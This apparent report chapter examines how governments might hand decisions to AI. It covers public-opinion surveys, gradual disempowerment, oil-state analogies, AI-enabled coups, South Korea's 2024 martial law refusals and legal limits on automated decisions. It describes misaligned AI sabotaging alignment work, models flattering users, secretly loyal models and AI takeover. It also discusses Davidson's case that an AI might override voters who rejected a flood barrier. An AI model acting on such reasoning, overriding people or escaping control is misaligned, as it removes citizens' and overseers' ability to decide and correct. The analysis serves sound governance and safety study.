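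The vaccine model can show why an autocrat might hand decisions to AI that still seems untrustworthy. No ruler can personally make every decision in a country, so the alternative to AI is usually a human official. Suppose officials' bias also averages 4 but has a standard deviation of 14, because the autocrat can't tell who is loyal. The expected loss from relying on them is 16 + 196 = 212. The AI system from the earlier example, at 160, is worse than the autocrat deciding alone, at 100, but better than the officials. With these figures, an autocrat would keep the most important decisions and give AI the ones that officials now make.

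The autocrat would then depend on whoever trains and maintains the system. A ruler can play one general off against another, but that is much harder when every office runs the same model and a few engineers can change it. The autocrat could have the model audited, but the auditors would also be subordinates whose loyalty is in doubt. A democracy can have rival parties inspect the same model, as Shulman suggests. Autocrats therefore have a stronger motive to replace their subordinates with AI, but fewer ways to check its loyalty.

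### Would citizens and officials accept it?

In recent surveys, support for letting AI decide has ranged from under 4% to 41%. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording.

The highest figure comes from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), a poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39. The question, printed in The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and asked about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. Support was 41%, with 49% opposed and 10% unsure. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, regards this as a dangerous trend. The question compares an imaginary, improved AI system with real politicians, so some of the support may just reflect contempt for Congress.

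Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, asked more directly about replacing politicians. They analysed 990 British and 2,117 Japanese responses to a November 2024 survey. Nearly four in five British respondents did not support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" at all. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions was higher, at 2.12 and 2.48, but still below the midpoint. The mention of robots may have put some people off.

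The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted another person to do so. Almost half (49.7%) preferred to decide for themselves while an AI helped them understand the issues. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted AI to decide. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes an earlier round, in which 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The samples are not nationally representative, and two-thirds of the people in the later one were under 35.

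Experiments support this. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German study in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported officials. People may also accept politicians sharing power with AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which over 60% of people approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

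Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a UK experiment using short descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions said that officials could not understand the system or easily stop relying on it, or that people could not challenge its decisions. The results suggest that support could fall once people notice that handing decisions to AI is hard to reverse, though people who get a faster tax refund might react differently from people who read a short description.

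Many citizens also doubt that governments will keep humans in charge. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey on government agencies' future use of AI. On average across OECD countries, 37% of people were confident that humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas, and 36% were not. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the United States how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 5% answered "a great deal", 18% "a fair amount", and 64% "not much" or "not at all".

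There is less evidence about officials. In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That makes AI as common an influence as experts and web searches, but it doesn't show whether any of these officials would let AI make a decision.

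### Should people hand over power to AI they can trust?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be "a grave mistake". The piece is a set of rough notes that mainly criticise the idea that people will slowly lose all influence to AI. Davidson writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, whereas aligned AI could be better in every respect. He compares keeping humans in charge when such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also argues that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, because a capable system that shares their aims would be more likely to achieve them. Davidson judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are what people would have wanted, not by who makes them.

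The opposing view is that self-government is valuable to people even when they do it badly. In 1861, John Stuart Mill imagined an all-seeing, benevolent despot and objected that the despot's subjects would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs. The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the grounds that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the right to command others. Many ordinary people seem to agree. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. One widely shared explanation was that "we humans are the ones affected" and so should decide.

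Davidson's comparison with a child is weaker than it looks, because parents decide for a ten-year-old partly on the understanding that the child will grow up and take over. A permanent handover to AI would have no such end. But Mill's worry depends on how people would live. People freed by AI from administrative chores might take more interest in politics, and most citizens of today's democracies already have little influence on national policy.

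If advisers are truthful, the two sides disagree about fewer cases than it first appears. When people can get excellent advice and still decide for themselves, they lose little by keeping control, except where speed or capacity matters. The hard cases arise when people reject good advice. Suppose a town's voters refuse to pay for a flood barrier after an AI system has correctly shown them that it would save hundreds of lives. On Davidson's view, a system that built the barrier anyway might serve them better. On the other view, the choice belongs to the town, though that is harder to say about children and others who had no vote.

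Handing power to AI too early may be irreversible, which is a reason for caution. A country that refuses this year can still hand over power later, when it has better ways to check whether the AI can be trusted. Waiting could also do harm if better government would have prevented a war or a pandemic in the meantime. How long people should wait depends mainly on how quickly those checks improve.

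## Who would hold power if the state no longer needed people to run it?

People could lose their influence over the state without any ruler choosing to give power to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of reasonable decisions. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI system that tries to take over.

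### Why governments serve their citizens

Elections give governments an obvious reason to serve citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on people may matter more, though it is less visible. All governments, including dictatorships, need workers to tax, officials to run ministries, and soldiers and police to keep control. They also need most people to obey the law voluntarily, because no government can coerce everyone all the time.

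The state's need for people has affected what it provides them. A state that depends on skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that depends on a willing army has a reason to extend political rights to its soldiers' families. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education and the rule of law and became democracies about two generations later.

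AI could remove the state's needs for people one at a time. About 60% of US GDP now goes to workers. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits from that work. Software could draft laws and assess benefit claims. Drones and automated surveillance could replace many soldiers and police officers, and might detect a protest movement before large crowds gathered.

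As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a government is considering a ban on trade unions. The ban would be worth 3 billion euros a year to the government, but would reduce people's taxable work by a tenth. If taxes on that work raise 60 billion, the ban costs 6 billion and the government holds back. Years later, AI companies pay most of the taxes and people's work raises only 15 billion. The ban now costs 1.5 billion, so the government goes ahead, even if its total revenue has tripled. In general, a government gains from such a measure if

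g > d·L + v,

where g is the benefit to the government, d is the share of people's taxable work that would be lost, and L is the revenue from that work. The last term, v, covers everything else that restrains the government, such as lost votes, protests and police who refuse orders.

AI directly reduces the state's need for people's labor, but people can keep a lot of influence through votes and protests even when the state needs little of their labor. Pensioners do little taxable work, yet democratic governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also have to explain why votes and protests would lose their force.

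### How effective authority could move

Their explanation is that formal authority would stay where it is while the work behind it moved to AI. A tax office, for example, might first use AI to answer letters, and make fewer mistakes as a result. It might then let AI assess returns because a neighbouring country does this at a tenth of the cost. AI might find so many loopholes that the tax code had to change every month, and only AI could draft the changes in time. Parliament would still vote on them and the minister would still sign, but hardly anyone in parliament or the ministry could write a different tax code or explain what was wrong with the one they were approving.

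Governments have a good reason for each step. They fear falling behind rival states, and AI is cheaper and faster than officials and doesn't take bribes or build a personal following. The results may also be popular. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which crime falls and public services improve while citizens have less and less say. In their worst outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get land, energy and other basic resources because AI-run activities outbid them, and the state treats them as a nuisance to manage.

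Taxing AI companies to replace people's lost wages with a government income could make the political problem worse. People wouldn't starve, but they would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Officials could then threaten to stop a protester's payments, which would give them more power than if they could only threaten a fine.

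Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this would be hard to reverse. Governments concentrate on visible crises, so they keep moving their best analysts from long-term work to emergencies. Rebuilding the lost expertise always seems less urgent than the latest crisis. Eventually the people who could check an AI system's plans have left or lost the skill, and the government has handed over control rather than delegated it. In Sahoo's simulations the handover takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if citizens have formal ways to contest AI decisions. Those figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not from observing any government, so they are not much use as a forecast. The loss of expertise is easier to believe, because organisations that stop doing a job often forget how to do it.

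### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need little from their citizens because oil income funds them. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent, arguing that people who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and that the government can use oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

Research on oil and democracy supports part of this. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, partly because they could tax lightly and spend heavily on security. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil may differ from others in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian.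 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalized foreign oil companies and started keeping most of the profits.

If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a good deal who owns the AI companies. A government that had absorbed its AI companies would resemble a modern oil state. A government that taxed three private AI companies would still not depend on its citizens, but it would have to keep those companies happy, so their executives might gain some of the influence that citizens had lost.

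The evidence that oil helps autocracies survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway had long been a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969. It has remained one, and it still taxes its people heavily. Taxation does not reliably produce democracy. The UAE introduced a value added tax in 2018 and a corporate tax in 2023, but its citizens still can't vote out their rulers.

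Oil states also differ in how they treat people they don't need. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies mostly live comfortably but have little political power, which is close to relative disempowerment. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich from oil while much of the population stayed poor. Oil money removes one reason to look after people, but rulers may have others, including fear of revolt. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits.

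The comparison with oil states probably understates the danger from AI. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but its rulers still need people to guard them and have to fear that those people might change sides. Bahrain reduced this risk by recruiting many foreigners into its police, and it called in Saudi and Emirati forces against protesters in 2011. A ruler with automated police would need neither foreign recruits nor help from other states. Oil also made only some governments less dependent on their people, whereas AI could affect all of them at roughly the same time, leaving fewer with a reason of their own to keep citizens strong.

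### Would leaders lose power too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts much of this argument as it applies to ordinary citizens, but disputes that it extends to everyone. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power unless AI were misaligned. He argues that power is more likely to become concentrated in very few people.

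Davidson first argues that if AI replaces all human labour, people would lose their wages, but the income from AI would still go to the people who own the companies and computers. AI systems could invest on the owners' behalf. Even if the law let AI systems earn wages, competition between huge numbers of copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may in effect own themselves, but Davidson sees no competitive pressure towards that, because a business owner can let AI make every decision without giving it the profits.

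Political leaders would have a similar advantage. If alignment is solved, they could ask a truthful AI adviser whether their current policies will cost them their power. Only a few dozen people would lead the main countries and companies, so they could negotiate limits on competition. Davidson thinks their situation is very likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the other retaliates in later rounds.

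Suppose two governments agree to keep people in charge of their armies, and each gets 3 points a year while the agreement holds. If one cheats, it gets 5 points that year, but the agreement then collapses and both get 1 point a year. A leader who values next year at least half as much as this year gains nothing by cheating. That changes if a one-year lead in military AI could win a war outright, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, because the loser couldn't retaliate later. Davidson's case for cooperation therefore depends on no one being able to win quickly.

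He also thinks that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, with help from AI, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond. He guesses that all humans becoming disempowered even though alignment is solved is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson constructs a scenario in which everyone loses, and he found it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries have AI systems that are slightly misaligned. The systems don't seek power, but they spend some resources on aims of their own that no person values. Deploying them is profitable, and users prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Users then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the idea that it's fine for an AI to pursue its own projects.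 People who object use less AI and so control a shrinking share of the economy.

This version depends on the slight misalignment lasting for years. Davidson doubts it would, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. If they were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. Otherwise, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

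His objection exposes a gap, because Kulveit and colleagues give several ways for citizens to lose influence but much less detail about how a president with obedient, truthful AI would lose it. They can reply that even if every system does what its office asked, the combined result may be something nobody wanted. A president could still ask an honest adviser about that result, though acting on the answer might mean confronting rival countries, companies and voters who like how things are going.

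Concentrated power could be disastrous for nearly everyone. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho finds the closest precedent in colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies.

### Would a personal AI representative help?

Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI that actively represented their interests might solve many of the problems of political oversight. The AI could read each month's tax changes, work out how they affected its user, and object. Kulveit considers this general remedy, without addressing Davidson, in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He thinks representatives would help somewhat but would not be enough, because companies and states would have AI too.

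He asks readers to imagine that individuals hold 60% of the influence in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. To extend this illustrative example, suppose a personal AI doubles what each individual can do, while companies and states can afford enough computing power to do ten times as much as before. Influence would then be split 120 to 200 to 200. Everyone would be more capable, but individuals' share would have fallen from 60% to 23%.

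Companies already have better lawyers than most people who sue them. Kulveit argues that AI would widen this gap by removing the limits companies face because their thinking happens in human brains. A clever plaintiff now faces at best another clever human, and a large company loses information and decides slowly as its staff try to coordinate. If both sides use AI, the company can run a stronger model for longer. Copies of that model can also share one plan, while the AIs representing millions of individuals have to reconcile those people's wishes.

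Kulveit says he doesn't know how much of an advantage stronger AI would have in negotiations. His research group tried to study AI systems bargaining with each other, but stopped almost all of that work for lack of money. Existing laws might limit the advantage, since a better model can't win every case if the judge is honest and the contract is clear.

A commenter on Kulveit's post proposes a government-run system that gives every citizen an equally powerful representative, with all the representatives debating under fixed rules, as in a parliament. This would deal with unequal computing power, but the government would have to run it fairly. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. Such a state would be hard to rely on, since the original worry was that states would lose their reasons to empower citizens. Citizens would have a better chance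 of getting such a system while governments still needed them.

Kulveit makes a good case that personal AI wouldn't preserve the current balance between individuals and large organisations. But he does not show that all humans would lose, because companies have shareholders and states have leaders. Another commenter asked him why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders. Unless there is a good answer, Davidson's prediction of concentrated power still looks more likely than everyone losing power.

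### Seizing power with AI

Power could also become concentrated much faster. In the past, overthrowing a government required soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the country running and many others to stay quiet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could replace this cooperation, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize power.

A head of state has the most direct route to power. A president could order the armed forces to buy drones and planning systems that obey the commander-in-chief, and replace senior officials with AI that follows the president's instructions. Each purchase can be legal and save money. If the president later cancels an election, there may be nobody left in the chain of command who can refuse to go along.

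A second danger is secret loyalties. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If an army then adopted the model, the people who trained it would have hidden control over the army's weapons. Models increasingly help to build their successors, so the model might also pass its loyalty on. A third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A small group with a much better model than anyone else's could run many thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons, while courts and rivals relied on older systems.

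Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, which are close to what a president would need for such a coup. But a company that could disable an army's AI would itself have dangerous power.

Unlike an AI takeover, this kind of coup works best if the AI is well aligned with the people giving the orders. Making AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of a takeover but increase the risk of a coup. The coup would also be very risky for its leader. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust AI with the operation and can't easily use people to supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, the leader would have removed everyone who could have stopped it.

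### What refusal did in South Korea

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He sent hundreds of soldiers and police officers to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand that he lift it. Yoon has argued that he wanted to maintain order. Some of the senior officers he sent said he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote, according to NY1's *South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol removed from office* (2025).

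Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times, including at 22:46, to let helicopters carrying special forces cross Seoul's airspace, because the people asking would not clearly explain the flight's purpose. The helicopters arrived at 23:40. The Asia Business Daily reports that Kim's official commendation credits him with delaying the troops by 42 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring out the lawmakers, but he told his troops to wait and not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands (I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes both refusals).

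The Assembly voted at about one in the morning to end martial law, so the soldiers who came by helicopter had roughly 80 minutes to stop the vote. Without Kim's refusals, they would have had about two hours and would have arrived while many lawmakers were probably still on their way.

Lawmakers and citizens helped the officers defeat Yoon by barricading the Assembly's entrances, as Just Security recounts, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Delury's *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* credits citizens, the legislature and the courts. But many people in uniform obeyed orders. The national police chief and his Seoul counterpart deployed about 300 police officers around the Assembly's entrances. The Constitutional Court later removed the national chief for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful, according to Star Tribune's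 *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the military dismissed three army officers accused of sending or transporting troops to the Assembly.

Refusal helped that night because it delayed Yoon, even though most of the chain of command kept working. Refusal doesn't always succeed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and other commanders carried out the order.

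Software that approved any flight ordered by military command would have cleared the helicopters in seconds, and a drone would not have hesitated at the bridge. But software could also have been stricter than Kim. Engineers could easily have written a rule that rejected every flight without a stated purpose, and career concerns would not have affected how the program applied it. Much would depend on who could change the rule. Yoon would have had to find a few engineers willing to change it, and they might have refused too. Automation would probably leave some people able to refuse, but far fewer, and a president could choose them more carefully.

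South Korea has since tried to make it easier to refuse unlawful orders. A law passed in July 2025 bars soldiers and police from the Assembly's grounds without the Speaker's consent, even under martial law (OPB, *One year on from martial law crisis*, 2025). The defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders (Amnesty International, *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*, 2025). In November the government announced plans to abolish rules that oblige officials to follow orders that may be unlawful (Hwang, *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*, 2025). A state with automated forces would need to build some equivalent of these protections into its systems.

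### A state that is too strong or too weak

All of these scenarios assume that someone still controls the state and that the state still matters. Bullock and colleagues also consider the opposite danger, that the state becomes too weak. They draw on the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a free society needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and provide services, and a population organised enough to restrain it. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that its population cannot restrain, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to enforce laws or provide services.

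The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one side. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy by bringing together large numbers of workers, which made it easier for them to organise and harder for others to suppress them. A general strike has little effect if machines keep the factories, ports and tax offices running.

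AI strengthens the state partly by making laws easier to enforce. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't apply them every time. Human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's driving software learned the habit from them. US regulators could see that the software did this everywhere, and in 2022 Tesla had to recall it. Applying the same standard to every human driver would seem oppressive, but it might also force legislators to repeal bad laws that people tolerate now because the police ignore them.

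The authors worry most that control inside government will become centralised. When thousands of officials apply a policy, each has some discretion, and together they can slow or soften a bad order. A single AI system could apply the same policy everywhere within hours. If a few people can direct that system, they will make the decisions unless someone has deliberately given others a say.

The state could become too weak if AI spreads faster outside government than inside it. Criminals could use AI to create false identities and financial structures that investigators can't follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more transactions than any regulator could read. People might start to rely on companies to provide security or settle disputes, and see less reason to obey or pay for a government that does these things badly. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and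 Leviathan Part III* describes this as the default for slow governments and predicts that they will either fragment or shrink to a few core tasks.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure the corridor by having language models score the power of state and society in different countries over time. Britain and the United States fall inside it. China leaves on the side of state dominance after 1949, and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores only about 3.2 for both state and society, while Colombia scores about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. The results mostly match Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification, but the models may have learned it from their book. The account of Congo also contains a dating error. It places a peak of state power under Mobutu before independence in 1960, but he took power in 1965. The scores are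 therefore weak evidence about how wide the corridor is, and they don't measure how AI affects it.

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the state is strong enough to act. The US government was able to take a leading AI model offline within days, which is hard to reconcile with an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to enforce its laws. But that model belonged to a company with an office, executives and something to lose. The government would have had much less success with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

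A country could also have both problems at once, with a state that feels despotic to a shopkeeper but barely affects a foreign AI company. Its tax agency might see every sale the shopkeeper makes and fine each mistake automatically, yet be unable to trace the profits the company moves through ten thousand subsidiaries.

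## What does the law let a government hand to a machine?

Most legal systems let software do a lot of government work, including simple decisions that no official looks at, but they still make a person or a public body answer for the result. This is because the ways of correcting bad government were designed for people. A court can question the official who rejected a bid for a city contract, a department can dismiss that official, and voters can remove the politician in charge. Officials who expect to explain a decision also tend to take more care over it. A city can switch off a faulty procurement system, but it can't make the system more careful by threatening to dismiss it.

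English law ties power to individuals especially closely. It developed without treating the state as a legal actor, and courts instead kept each official within the limits of their powers (Sales, 2025, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*). Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, is somewhat hopeful because judges later adapted these rules to large bureaucracies. Software can help by applying a rule consistently across more cases than anyone could remember and by recording every step, although the record is of little use to a court if nobody can interpret it.

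### How far five rules go

| Rule | What it requires | Highest level it seems to permit |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | A law, a contract or consent before software alone makes a serious decision about someone | 2 by default, 4 if a law authorises it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | 4, if someone can intervene |
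| Germany, section 35a | A law that permits automation, and no discretion | 4 for fixed rules, 2 for everything else |
| Britain, the *Carltona* rule | An official who acts for the minister | 2, or 4 where a statute allows computers to decide |
| United States, limits on outside decision-makers | An agency that keeps the final decision | 3 |

None of these rules permits Level 5, where AI holds final authority in law.

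Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Governments mostly need the last exception. For example, a parliament could let software decide housing benefit claims, but claimants would have to be able to give their side, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

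A ministry might try to avoid all this by having an official sign whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the EU made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score but kept its weightings secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing such a score is itself a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and here banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. If the court had counted only the refusal as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it.

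The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency that buys fraud scores and stops payments to nearly everyone who scores badly. The score would then need its own legal basis, even if an official signed every letter. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on a German court's factual finding about how lenders behaved. Someone challenging a government would need similar evidence of how often officials depart from the scores, and agencies seldom publish that evidence.

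Article 14 of **the EU's AI Act** requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding an output or stopping the system. High-risk uses include many decisions about benefits, policing and migration. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it seems to allow Level 4. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

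None of this applies yet. The oversight duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the uses listed in the act is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

**Germany** has the clearest rule. Since 2017, section 35a of its administrative procedure law has allowed a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Tax offices follow a separate but similar rule. Software can assess an ordinary return without an official seeing it, but a taxpayer who explains something unusual in a free-text box gets a human assessor.

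Legislators can change which decisions software may make by rewriting the law. Suppose an official may waive a fee in cases of hardship. If parliament changes the rule to waive the fee for anyone earning under €1,100 a month, software can decide, but someone who earns €1,150 and has just lost their home must pay. Sales warns that governments may oversimplify a policy problem in this way to make it easier to automate.

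Britain's rule on who may act for a minister long predates AI. In *Carltona* (1943), the owners of a factory objected that an official, not the minister, had decided to requisition it. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was legally the minister's, because no minister could deal personally with everything and the minister still had to answer to Parliament.

It is unclear whether a program can stand in for a minister in the same way. Parliament has settled the question for some decisions, such as social security matters, which a 1998 act lets a computer decide if an official is responsible for operating it. Elsewhere, it remains unclear whether an automated system may lawfully perform a particular statutory function, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has taken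 on a project about this. Parliament loosened Britain's version of Article 22 in 2025, so the main remaining doubts come from public law rather than privacy law. New Zealand also has no overarching law on the subject, and its commission began a review in April 2026 (New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026)).

American courts have ruled on a related question, whether the government can hand power to private companies and other outsiders. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that agencies may take advice from outsiders but need clear permission from Congress to let them make decisions.

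A 2025 Supreme Court case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, shows how little an agency may need to do to remain the legal decision-maker. The Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies a fee to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, and a private company prepares the financial projections behind the fee. The court upheld the arrangement because the company advises and the commission decides. Yet under the commission's rules, the projections and the resulting fee rate count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days, which is very close to Level 3.

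An AI system that an agency ran itself might not count as an outsider. Level 5 would face a stronger obstacle. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not issue decisions that were final within the executive branch, because the Senate had not confirmed them. A senior official confirmed by the Senate had to be able to review their decisions. An AI system probably could not have more independence than those judges.

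### Nuclear weapons and other reserved decisions

Governments have been firmest about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The statement is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems, but it requires them to give up little, since neither president has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

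Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act passed the following month. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

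These commitments cover the decision to launch more clearly than the information behind it. A president told that missiles are approaching may have only minutes to respond. If AI has combined the radar and satellite data, estimated the chance of a false alarm and ranked the options, it is formally at Level 1, but the president may still have no realistic way to disagree with it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to retaliate if a first strike killed the country's leaders, left a similar gap. By most accounts a crew in a bunker had to make the final launch, but they would have relied on sensors to know that the war had begun.

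Some countries also reserve judgements about people for humans. When a French court has to assess someone's behaviour, the law bars it from basing its decision on automated processing that evaluates their personality. The AI Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them. US policy is looser for non-nuclear weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can allow automatic defensive guns.

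### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used very simple software. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, it would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total. She would owe nothing, but would have to find old payslips to prove it.

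Officials had used averaging before, but usually with further checks. From 2016 the agency removed most of those checks and went from about 20,000 compliance reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). It collected about A$750 million in unlawful debts.

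The scheme was hard to stop, partly because the government expected it to save a lot of money. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis, but ministers and officials went ahead. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled against individual debts. The department did not appeal, so no higher court set a precedent, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for a court to decide.

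A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, finally succeeded. By the time the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, it had stopped relying on averaging alone. It later refunded the money and settled a class action. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found the scheme unfair and illegal. Santow and Sacher (2026) put the cost of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion, and note that the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases.

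Australian welfare law already allowed computers to make decisions, but this did not change what the agency had to prove. The main legal fault in Robodebt was that the agency had no sound evidence for the debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials handled the cases, but the harm was at least as severe. The tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance and checked them afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications officials should examine. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the officials who received high-risk files were not told why the model had rated them that way.

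Harsh rules made these checks disastrous for families. For example, the state might pay €10,000 of a family's €12,000 childcare bill, leaving the parents to pay €2,000. If they could prove they had paid only €1,500, the authority might reclaim the entire €10,000. It also stopped payments to whole groups of parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion. It classed many of them as deliberately or grossly at fault, which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

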